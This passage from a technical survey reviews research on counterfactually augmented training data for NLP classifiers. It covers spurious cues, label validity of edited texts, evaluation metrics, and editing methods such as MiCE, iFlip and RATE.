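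The same experiment on natural language inference (NLI) is less convincing. It used SNLI pairs in which annotators had highlighted the words that justify the label. Replacing the highlighted words lowered BERT's accuracy on one part of MultiNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing the other words lowered it to 70.8%. But the researchers used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. Many of these had more highlighted words than other words, so, as the researchers acknowledge, replacing the highlighted words often changed more of the text.

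These experiments show which words matter but not what a classifier learns from CAD. To test that, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison between CAD and the same number of original reviews, this time on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. CAD again made BERT more accurate, with scores of 83.3% on Amazon reviews, 82.8% on Twitter posts and 86.6% on Yelp reviews. They also tried four programs that rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment, and the best gave accuracies of 78.4%, 79.3% and 84.7%. Human revisions were therefore more useful, at least compared with the rewriting programs of 2017 to 2020.

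### Revised pairs against the same number of ordinary pairs

The benefit did not carry over to NLI. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on three sets of SNLI data:

- 8,300 original and revised pairs from the crowd-revised dataset
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs
- the 1,700 original pairs from which workers had made the revisions

They then tested the models on the more varied texts of MultiNLI. The model trained on CAD did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The revisions helped by adding data, and ordinary pairs would have helped about as much.

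One likely reason is that revised examples repeat most of the original wording. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, and the CAD pairs contained 42,500. The 1,700 originals contained 21,500, so adding almost four times as many revised pairs only doubled that number.

On the test in which every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", the model trained on CAD did worse than both of the others, including the one trained on a fifth as much data. Huang and colleagues suspected that the revisions had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

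### When revising is cheaper than writing

Comparing datasets of equal size puts CAD at a disadvantage if a revision costs less than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, therefore compared datasets of equal cost. They had crowd workers revise yes-or-no questions from BoolQ by adding or removing up to four words, usually so that the answer changed. They started with 4,000 questions and ended up with 17,000.

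Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and a revision costs $r$. A group of $c$ questions, one original and $c - 1$ revisions, then costs $1 + (c-1)r$, and a budget $b$ pays for $C$ groups:

$$b = \big(1 + (c - 1)\,r\big) \times C$$

With a budget of 1,500 units and groups of four, the numbers come out as follows:

| Cost of a revision ($r$) | Original questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
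| 0.6 | about 535 | about 2,140 |
| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |

Khashabi and colleagues compared training datasets with and without revised questions on the same budget, which pays for 1,500 separate questions if none are revised. RoBERTa-large did about equally well with either dataset when a revision cost as much as a new question, and better with the revised questions when a revision cost at most 0.6 times as much. They paid $0.20 per revision and assumed that a new question would cost $0.60. At that ratio, they estimated that using revisions gave a gain of about 10% on the expert-written BoolQ contrast sets and 5% on MultiRC, another reading comprehension dataset.

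The MultiRC result is better evidence that the benefit extends beyond edited questions, because nobody had edited the MultiRC questions to change their answers. But the test had only 260 questions, so a 5% gain is at most 13 more correct answers. The price of a new question is also the least well-supported number in the argument. Based on a 2020 study of data collection, Huang and colleagues assume that workers take about as long to revise an NLI pair as to write a new one. If so, CAD have no cost advantage for NLI.

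### Complete and incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* why CAD can even do harm. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something", which the premise entails. A worker turns it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, but only the verb differs in this training pair, so a model that counts words would learn to use the verb and ignore the number.

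They worked this out with a linear model. Each text has robust features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change from one dataset to another. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the features follow normal distributions with variance 1:

$$x_{r1} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_{r1}, I), \qquad x_{r2} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_{r2}, I), \qquad x_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

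Here $x_{r1}$ stands for the robust features that editors change, $x_{r2}$ for the robust features they leave alone, and $x_s$ for the spurious features. The vectors $\mu$ describe how strongly each group is tied to the label. The robust features together are as strongly tied to the label as the spurious ones, so $\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_{r2}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_s\rVert^2 = 1$. Let $a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ be the share of the robust evidence that the editors change.

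An edit reverses the label and moves the edited features to where they would typically be for the new label. A complete edit does this to all robust features, and an incomplete edit only to $x_{r1}$. After an incomplete edit, $x_{r2}$ looks just like a spurious feature, because it has the same value under both labels. Linear regression on unlimited data gives these weights:

| Training data | $x_{r1}$ | $x_{r2}$ | $x_s$ | Error |
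|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | $\mu_{r1}/3$ | $\mu_{r2}/3$ | $\mu_s/3$ | $1/6$ |
| CAD, complete edits | $\mu_{r1}/2$ | $\mu_{r2}/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| CAD, incomplete edits | $\mu_{r1}/(1+a)$ | 0 | 0 | $\dfrac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$ |

The error is the average squared difference from the output of the ideal model, which uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. It applies to test texts in which the spurious features no longer have any relation to the label. CAD with incomplete edits are worse than no CAD at all when

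$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)} > \frac{1}{6}, \quad \text{that is, when } a < \frac{1}{2}$$

Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.767 instead, but their proof contains a mistake. Multiplying out the squared difference gives three terms:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - \frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

In the published proof, the last term is $a$ instead of $2a/(1+a)$. The proof treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated, but they tend to rise and fall together because both depend on the label. The mistake changes the conclusion when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.767. For example, if editors change 60% of the robust evidence, the correct error is 0.125, so CAD help, but the published formula gives 0.275, which would mean that they do harm.

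The correction does not change the main conclusion that CAD can do harm if editors change too little of the evidence. The threshold also depends on the strength of the cue. If $\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2$ is $s$ instead of 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of $1/(1+s)$. For a weak cue with $s = 0.25$, editors have to change more than 80% of the robust evidence before CAD become worthwhile, because removing a weak cue helps little. No one can measure $a$ in real text, so the model can be used to explain how CAD might fail but not to predict whether a particular dataset will.

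### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Joshi and He sorted the crowdworkers' SNLI revisions by the kind of edit to see whether this happens in practice. A word swap replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running". A phrase swap replaces a short phrase without changing the rest of the sentence's structure. A quantity edit changes a number word, such as "many" to "three". The other kinds are insertions, deletions and changes to a negation.

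They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 revisions of one kind, and compared this model with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each test set also contained originals and revisions of one kind. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results in bold where the training and test revisions are of the same kind.

| Trained on | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
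|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | **79.7** | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | **79.3** | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | **75.3** | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. Testing this model only on insertions would have shown only the improvement. Testing a correction on the same kind of edit used in training can therefore overstate its benefit. This may apply to the 95.1% that BERT scored on crowd-revised reviews, since it had been trained on other crowd-revised reviews.

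Some of the losses in the table are less certain than they look. The negation test has only 80 examples, so a 14-point difference is about 11 examples. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples of training pairs, the model trained on word swaps did better than the ordinarily trained model on all six tests, not just the one for word swaps. The model trained on insertions still did worse on negation, scoring 57.8% compared with 66.8% for the ordinarily trained model.

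The harm also depends on how much of the training data consists of revisions. When only 10% of 7,000 training pairs were insertions, the model scored 77.3% on negation, the same as a model trained on ordinary pairs. On BoolQ, where revisions made up about 7% of the training questions, training on one kind of edit often improved accuracy on others. For example, training on word swaps raised accuracy on quantity edits from 61.0% to 70.8%.

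Joshi and He kept the number of SNLI training pairs at 1,400 and added one kind of edit at a time. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the edits became more varied. Collecting more revisions is a less reliable way to get this benefit, because workers may keep making the same kinds of edits. CAD did better on MultiNLI than ordinary SNLI pairs when there were fewer than about 2,000 training pairs. With more pairs, the benefit of CAD leveled off and ordinary pairs did better. In reading comprehension, adding more revised questions made the model worse on MultiRC.

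This helps to reconcile the positive and negative results. A small set of ordinary examples may not cover much of the robust evidence, so revisions can help by pointing a model to the important words. They help less when the set is larger, because it covers more of that evidence, or when the pretrained model is stronger. Training on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) raised BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, well within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

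One response is to change the training method instead of the edits. *PairCFR* (2024) trains on the crowd's original and revised texts using contrastive learning, which compares examples directly. But a method that focuses on the differences between an original and its revision still depends on what the editor chose to change.

### How revisions can strengthen a cue

Joshi and He also found that hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions even more often in the CAD than in the original pairs. This fits the workers' habit of inserting "no" to turn a hypothesis into a contradiction. Revising only the premises would avoid the problem.

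The researchers tested the consequences on two sets of MultiNLI pairs:

| Trained on | "And false is not true" added | Natural negation, not a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| CAD | 49.6% | 55.7% |

The second column is better evidence of reliance on negation, since earlier tests with "and true is true" showed that almost any added phrase can lower a model's accuracy. But negation may not explain all of that column's 7.6-point gap. RoBERTa trained on CAD was 3.8 points less accurate on MultiNLI in general, which could account for about half the gap.

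The revisions strengthened a second cue. When more than 90% of the words in a hypothesis also occurred in the premise, the pair was an entailment more often in the CAD than in the original data. Models trained on either dataset scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where this cue points to the wrong answer.

### Sentiment, sexism and hate speech

The results are more encouraging for tasks in which a classifier judges a single text. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to detect negative sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They replaced a quarter or half of the original training texts with revised ones, keeping the total number the same. They left revised texts out of their main test sets to avoid inflating the scores of models trained on such texts. The table gives BERT's macro F1, where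 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Same source, originals | Same source, CAD | Other source, originals | Other source, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD), BERT loses accuracy on texts from the original dataset's source and gains some on texts from another source. This is expected if training on CAD reduces reliance on cues that work only in the original dataset. In an analysis of which words the models used, those trained on CAD also gave more weight to words that express what the task measures.

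Two label-preserving edits gave less support for training on CAD. Sen and colleagues replaced names with other names and words with synonyms, and concluded that models trained on CAD performed as well under these edits as models trained without it. That conclusion doesn't hold for synonyms in hate speech, where the score fell from 0.93 to 0.85 with CAD but only from 0.98 to 0.96 without it.

For sexism, the most useful revisions changed the gendered words themselves, as when a worker turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". About 79% of the sexism revisions were of this kind. But these revisions also remove words like "females" from the non-sexist version, so a classifier may learn that the words themselves are a sign of sexism. This was more likely because workers only revised sexist texts into non-sexist ones.

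A second study, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), checked for this problem using posts that mention a gender or another identity, some abusive and some harmless. One test set came from ordinary posts, and the other was HateCheck, a set of sentences written to be difficult. The table shows BERT's errors after training on originals (before the slash) and on CAD (after the slash).

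| Task and test set | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, ordinary posts | 16% / 37% | 64% / 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% / 49% | 57% / 41% |
| Hate speech, ordinary posts | 36% / 43% | 44% / 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% / 8% | 35% / 13% |

In the first three rows, CAD made the classifier flag more harmless posts and miss fewer abusive ones. Part of the change may therefore be that the classifier flags more posts of every kind, which a developer could correct by raising the probability threshold for a flag. Comparing the models at thresholds where they catch the same share of abusive posts would show how much of the increase in wrongly flagged posts remains. Such an increase could be serious, because people who describe abuse they have suffered often use the same words as their abusers.

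The kind of edit may explain why the last row is an exception. More than half of the hate speech revisions changed words that express a feeling, and fewer than a quarter changed a word for a group of people. The classifier could learn from these revisions that "I absolutely adore Muslims" is harmless. Sen and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of edits led to fewer false alarms on HateCheck than training on edits to identity words alone, without lowering the overall score for hate speech.

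### Revisions written by language models

Language models have made revisions much cheaper, which revives the cost argument for CAD. Román Jaimes both trained and tested models on the premises that GPT-5 mini rewrote. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had to approve each new pair. He trained ELECTRA-Small further on the resulting 14,631 revisions of SNLI training pairs, together with their originals.

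He tried training on these pairs alone and on an equal mix of these pairs and ordinary SNLI pairs, choosing a new random sample of ordinary pairs for each pass through the data.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Further training on CAD alone | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training on CAD and ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The improvement in consistency is large, but the test does not show that the model has stopped relying on cues in general. GPT-5 mini rewrote the premises for both training and testing, so ELECTRA-Small may have learned how GPT-5 mini typically changes a premise. The same models also checked both sets of premises, and the test focused on ten of the strongest cue phrases. The premises that crowd workers revised in 2019 would be a fairer test, as would cue phrases left out of the training data.

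Román Jaimes attributes the drop to 84.1% to forgetting, meaning that further training overwrote what the model had learned earlier. The mix of labels may also have contributed. GPT-5 mini turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so none of the rewritten pairs was neutral. Only a sixth of the CAD pairs were neutral, compared with a third of ordinary SNLI pairs. Training on them could lead a model to answer "neutral" less often, which would help on the contrast test and hurt on ordinary pairs. Adding ordinary pairs raises the neutral share to a quarter, so it would reduce this problem as well as forgetting. A contrast set with equal numbers of all three labels would help separate the two explanations.

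*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a similar gap between edited and ordinary texts for models that judge the opinion about one aspect of a product or service. Adding automatically checked revisions to the training data raised accuracy on ordinary test texts from 87.2% to 88.4%, and the score on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. Prompt-generated revisions without these checks raised the score on edited pairs only to 68.7%, so the checks seem to matter. The gain from checked revisions was about ten times as large on edited pairs as on ordinary texts, which could mean that the model relies less on spurious cues or that it has become familiar with the edits.

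Automatic checks can also remove useful revisions. *Macro* (2026) describes a procedure that adds a revision to the training data only if a model gives it the intended label. If that model relies on a spurious cue, it will tend to reject revisions in which the cue points to the wrong label, even though training on them could reduce reliance on the cue. The procedure also tests the trained models on the original test set, where spurious cues still predict the label, so higher accuracy there would not show that the models rely on them less.

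*iFlip* (2026) uses a more informative design. It compares classifiers trained on model-written revisions with classifiers trained on human-written ones, and tests both kinds on ordinary texts and on human-written revisions. Learning a language model's editing habits helps a classifier less on human-written test revisions than on model-written ones, although the human editors may favor some of the same edits.

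Tests of this kind have had mixed results. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) added model-written revisions to the training data for two tasks in several languages and tested the classifiers on human-written revisions. On SIB200, a topic classification dataset, performance on the human-written revisions generally improved in all languages. On XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset, it fell in English but rose clearly in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili when the training revisions covered several languages. The English result agrees with Huang and colleagues' 2020 finding for human revisions.

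Most of these studies train small classifiers. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that the use of CAD to fine-tune large language models "has received limited attention". RoBERTa gained less from CAD than BERT did, so the results for small models may overstate the benefit for larger ones.

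## Wrong labels and unnatural wording in edited texts

Tests with edited texts assume that every edited text has the right label and reads much like an ordinary one. If either assumption fails, a classifier can appear to rely on a spurious cue when it does not. The bigger risk is poor label validity, which means that human readers would not give an edited text its assigned label. A correct answer from the classifier is then counted as an error.

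### How an edit ends up with the wrong label

An edit meant to keep the label can change it. Suppose that a program replaces "horror" with "romantic" in every review, including this negative one:

"This horror film never scared me once."

If a tester changes "horror" to "romantic" in "This horror film never scared me once", the sentence is no longer a complaint, because failing to scare people is a fault in a horror film but not in a romantic one. A sound classifier may then stop predicting "negative", and the tester will wrongly conclude that it relies on the genre word.

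An edit meant to change the label can be incomplete. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones. One edited review fits neither label well because it calls the film "without a doubt the best movie" but still gives it "a 2 instead of a 1".

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in a baseball report that Llama 3 tried to turn into business news. In the edited version, the pitcher Randy Johnson strikes out "14 deals" and his team ends its losing streak "in the stock market". Readers would disagree about whether this is business news or sports.

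### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a classifier is right on a share $a$ of correctly labeled texts, and that a share $e$ of the labels in an edited test set are wrong. In a task with two labels, a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one, so the classifier matches it only by misreading the text. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

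With $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0.06$, this gives 0.893 + 0.003 = 0.896, or 89.6%. The false drop is $e(2a - 1)$, or 5.4 points here.

An error rate of 6% is realistic, since Ravuru and Srivastava found that rate in their audit of 100 edits. But the sample is small, and six errors are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, which would mean a false drop of 2 to 11 points.

Errors at this rate could explain some published results. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT, trained on 19,000 film reviews, scored 4.9 points lower on the crowd's revisions. Wrong labels on 5.7% of those revisions would explain the drop, though the true share of wrong labels is probably lower because the researchers read every revision.

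Wrong labels raise the score of a classifier that usually gets the edited texts wrong. If a cue-following classifier is right on 20% of correctly labeled edits, the same 6% of wrong labels raises its score to 23.6%. Label errors therefore shrink the gap between the scores of sound and cue-following classifiers.

Wrong labels lower contrast consistency more because one wrong label spoils a whole set. If each set has four edited texts and 6% of the labels are wrong at random, only $0.94^4$, or 78%, of the sets have four correct labels, so even a perfect classifier could not score above 78%.

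Real label errors are not random and are probably more common on subtle edits, which classifiers also tend to misclassify. When a classifier makes the same mistake as the editor, its wrong answer matches the wrong label, so the false drop can be smaller than the formula predicts.

### Measuring size, fluency and validity

The usual measure of an edit's size is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the original to the edited text, divided by the number of words in the original. Here are four edits of "A tedious horror film with a dull script", which has eight words:

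| Edited review | Size | Likely human label |
|---|---|---|
| "A boring horror film with a weak script." | 0.25 | Negative |
| "A gripping horror film with a clever script." | 0.25 | Positive |
| "A gripping horror film with a dull script." | 0.125 | Unclear |
| "I loved every minute of it." | 1 | Positive |

The first two edits are the same size, but only one changes the label. A label-changing edit also needs to keep the suspected cue, and the size of the edit doesn't show whether it does. For example, "I loved every minute of it" is clearly positive but no longer mentions horror.

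Embedding similarity compares whole texts instead of counting words. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers $\mathbf{e}(x)$, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{similarity}(x, x') = \frac{\mathbf{e}(x)^\top \mathbf{e}(x')}{\lVert\mathbf{e}(x)\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{e}(x')\rVert}$$

Two opposite reviews of one film can be very similar because they discuss the same things, so this measure does not show whether the label changed either. Similarity also depends on the task. Changing a news article's topic requires changing much of its content, which lowers the similarity however careful the editor is.

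For fluency, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text. For a text of $n$ words or word pieces $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. Lower values mean more predictable text, which is not always better. For example, correcting a reviewer's typos lowers perplexity but is an unintended change. Perplexity also does not detect contradictions, since "a gripping horror film with a dull script" is fluent.

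The label flip rate is the share of edited texts on which a model's prediction changes. Some researchers use the same name for an estimate of how often the correct label changed, which is confusing because a model's prediction can change even when the correct label doesn't.

The only direct way to check whether the labels of edited texts are correct is to ask people to label the texts. These annotators should not see the intended label, because people easily accept a label suggested to them. They also need a way to mark a text as unclear, or mixed reviews will get arbitrary labels.

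People can rate other qualities at the same time. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators checked edits meant to make a research paper's argument unsound, and judged that 90.2% did so, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. The share that met all three criteria could be anywhere from 61% to 79%, so separate percentages can make a set of edits look better than it is.

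### Letting a classifier decide the label

Because human labeling is slow, many researchers let a classifier decide whether an edit changed the label. This is circular if the classifier may follow the cue under test. Suppose that a model that labels horror "negative" and romance "positive" checks three edits of the tedious horror review, and that the tester keeps only those on which the model gives the intended label:

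| Edited review | Intended label | Model's answer | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A gripping horror film with a clever script." | Positive | Negative | No |
| "A tedious romantic film with a dull script." | Negative | Positive | No |
| "A gripping romantic film with a clever script." | Positive | Positive | Yes |

The filter removes the two edits that could reveal the model's reliance on the cue and keeps only the third, so the model scores 100%. It would also score 100% if the tester kept all three edits and used the model's answers as the new labels. Using a second classifier trained on the same data would help little, since it has probably learned the same cue.

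Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared different models as judges of whether an edit had changed a text's label. Five language models edited film reviews, SNLI pairs and news articles, using two prompting methods. Either the editor itself or other models then judged the edits. For comparison, 90 people labeled a sample of 45 edits from each combination of editor, method and dataset, with at least two people per edit.

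The table shows the percentage of edits that changed the label, according to each judge. Qwen2.5-7B made the edits using a method that first picks out important words. The paper reports only differences from the human rate, so these figures are reconstructed from them.

| Judge | News | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the editor itself | 59.6 | 85.8 | 55.8 |
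| BERT, trained on the dataset | 35.4 | 85.0 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4, an unrelated model without such training | 60.8 | 86.2 | 65.4 |

On film reviews, the three models' rates were within about a point of one another but more than 20 points above the human rate. Agreement among automatic judges is therefore not enough to show that they are right.

Across all combinations, unrelated judges not trained on the dataset did best. They were closest to the human rate 2.17 times as often as they were furthest from it. For unrelated judges trained on the dataset, the ratio was 0.54. The trained judges generally had the highest accuracy on ordinary texts, so accuracy on those texts is a poor guide to choosing a judge. Even the best judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 points, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the edits.

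The advice about choosing a judge is sensible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. It compares overall rates, so a judge could match the human rate while accepting different edits. The rate also includes every answer that differs from the original gold label, so a judge's ordinary mistakes count as successful edits. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored only 50.9% on unedited SNLI pairs, so about half of those pairs would count as label changes.

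The human results are also open to doubt. People found a changed label in 100% of the sampled SNLI edits for all ten combinations of editor and method, but agreement among annotators was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55). Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords such as "stock market" swayed people. That doesn't fit the film reviews well, because people accepted fewer of those edits than the models did. A problem with the survey may explain the results better, especially since its instructions described the edited texts as "explanations" of a model's behavior.

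Using the same model as editor and judge makes sense for studying that model's own decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had each of ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models classify a text, edit it to change its own answer, and classify the result. The flip rate, or how often the edit changed the model's answer, rose by about 12 points with each doubling in model size. This suggests that larger models are better at changing their own answers, but it does not show that their edits changed the correct label.

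A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote responses, and then GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored the rewrites. Both judges are OpenAI models, so they may make some of the same errors.

### From Polyjuice to MiCE

Early editing programs based on language models differed in how much control they had over the label. For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of related sentences from several datasets. A user can choose where to edit a sentence and how, such as by adding a negation, changing a quantity or deleting a phrase, but cannot request a particular label. People therefore still have to label the results, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found leftover placeholder words in some of Polyjuice's sentences and removed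 them before asking people to rate the text.

MiCE, by contrast, aims for a particular answer from a particular classifier. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, designed it to explain predictions by finding small edits that change them. It works in four steps:

1. Remove the words that most influence the classifier from a set of training texts, and train the language model T5 to fill the gaps when given the label.
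2. Remove the most influential words from the text to be edited, give T5 the opposite label, and have it fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Vary the share of words removed, up to 55%, to find a small edit that works, and use the most promising versions as starting points for another round if necessary.
4. Stop when the classifier gives the opposite answer.

This is slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review, but it changed a RoBERTa-large classifier's answer on all 5,000 IMDb reviews in the test. The edits averaged 0.17 to 0.19 in size, depending on how Ross and colleagues trained T5.

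MiCE can reveal cues that nobody suspected. One positive review praises the "outstanding acting abilities" of the cast and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier's prediction changed to "negative". Ross and colleagues then looked at 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. Ratings such as "10/10" and "8/10" were among the words that MiCE removed most disproportionately to make the classifier predict "negative", which is good evidence that the classifier relied heavily on them.

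The same example shows why MiCE's edits need human labels before anyone uses them as test data. The review with "4/10" is still full of praise, so "positive" is probably the better label, but MiCE counts the edit as a success because the classifier predicted "negative". A tester who used "negative" as the label would mark the classifier correct for ignoring the praise.

### MiCE and human editors

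Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with expert edits from the IMDb contrast sets, using 76 reviews on which the expert's edit had changed the classifier's answer. To measure fluency, they hid one word at a time and calculated T5's loss in predicting it. They then divided the average loss for the edited text by the average loss for the original, so a value below 1 means the edited text is more predictable.

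| | Human edits | MiCE edits |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Fluency | 1.01 | 0.949 |

MiCE's edits were slightly larger than the experts' edits, and both were about as fluent as the original texts. Ross and colleagues did not report whether people thought MiCE's edits had changed the sentiment. The comparison also leaves out any expert edits that did not change the classifier's answer, which are the ones most likely to reveal reliance on a cue.

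On average, MiCE changed only 29.8% of the original words that the experts had changed. This low overlap does not mean that MiCE edited the wrong words, since two crowd workers who revised the same review also shared only about 41% of their edited positions. MiCE also targets words that matter to the classifier, and these may include spurious cues that an expert would leave alone.

### iFlip and the pressure to change the answer

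Newer methods give general-purpose language models several attempts at each edit. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduced iFlip, in which a language model edits a text and a classifier labels the result. If the label is not the intended one, the language model tries again with feedback, which may be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique. The process stops as soon as the classifier gives the intended label, because further attempts sometimes undid a successful edit.

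Repeated attempts raise the flip rate, but they also give the editor more chances to find a mistake by the classifier. Suppose that each edit that leaves the correct label unchanged has a 3% chance of changing the classifier's answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 such edits changes the answer is $1 - 0.97^{15}$, or 37%. If the editor stops at the first change in the classifier's answer, the edit that is kept will then have the wrong label.

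A higher flip rate does not guarantee better training data. In Wang, Wang and Feldhus's tests, edits guided by written critiques had a slightly higher flip rate than edits guided by one of the lists of influential words (98.4% against 96.8%). But on human-written revisions of film reviews, a classifier trained on the critique-guided edits scored 72.0%, compared with 90.3% for one trained on the word-list edits.

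For SNLI, adding iFlip's edited premises to the training data gave accuracies of 27% to 33% on the crowd's revised premises, compared with 33.4% without any revisions and 50.9% with human revisions. Wrong labels are a plausible reason, although the edits may also have been unhelpful in other ways. The three participants in a user study rated how complete, satisfying and practical the edits were as explanations, but they saw only news articles and did not relabel the edits, so the study does not show whether wrong labels were the cause.

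### Why small, fluent and valid edits are hard to get

The smallest edit often leaves a text with mixed sentiment. To make "A tedious horror film with a dull script" positive, an editor has to change both criticisms, and a long review may contain a dozen. Changing more of them makes the new label clearer, but it also makes the edit larger, and the surrounding sentences may need changes to stay fluent. A complete rewrite can be clear and fluent, but it may remove the cue that the test is supposed to keep.

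The iFlip results show part of this trade-off. The table compares edits that Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) made from a single prompt with edits it made using iFlip with written critiques. The flip rate measures how often the edits change a BERT classifier's prediction, so it is only a rough substitute for label validity.

| Texts and method | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
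| Film reviews, single prompt | 92.4% | 0.868 | 34.9 |
| Film reviews, iFlip | 99.6% | 0.895 | 36.9 |
| News, single prompt | 41.6% | 0.707 | 56.6 |
| News, iFlip | 90.0% | 0.527 | 63.9 |
| SNLI premises, single prompt | 40.2% | 0.903 | 41.5 |
| SNLI premises, iFlip | 56.6% | 0.821 | 69.5 |

On news and SNLI, iFlip changed more answers, but its texts were less similar to the originals and less predictable. On film reviews, it improved both the flip rate and similarity, probably because replacing a few opinion words is often enough. Changing more answers therefore usually means less similar and less predictable texts, but a better editor can sometimes avoid this trade-off.

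Better prompts do not remove the tradeoff between keeping edits small and changing the model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models asked to edit an input to change their own answer usually succeed but change much more than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and more often changed words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the models' answers less often.

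In cue tests, a clear label should take priority over a small edit, because even a tiny edit with a doubtful label can make a sound classifier appear faulty. A slightly larger edit is still useful if its label is clear and the cue is intact.

### Rewriting twice

Language models often make unintended changes when they edit text. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change one feature of a review and nothing else, it also corrected typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrections.

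Their method, RATE, rewrites each text twice. The first rewrite changes the feature and the second changes it back. The comparison uses only the two rewrites, so that GPT-4o's habits affect both sides. For texts that have the feature at the start, the estimated effect on a model's score $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(\text{second rewrite}_i) - f(\text{first rewrite}_i)\big]$$

Reber and colleagues mainly studied reward models, which score how good a response is and help to train chatbots. In one test, the feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr":

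| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

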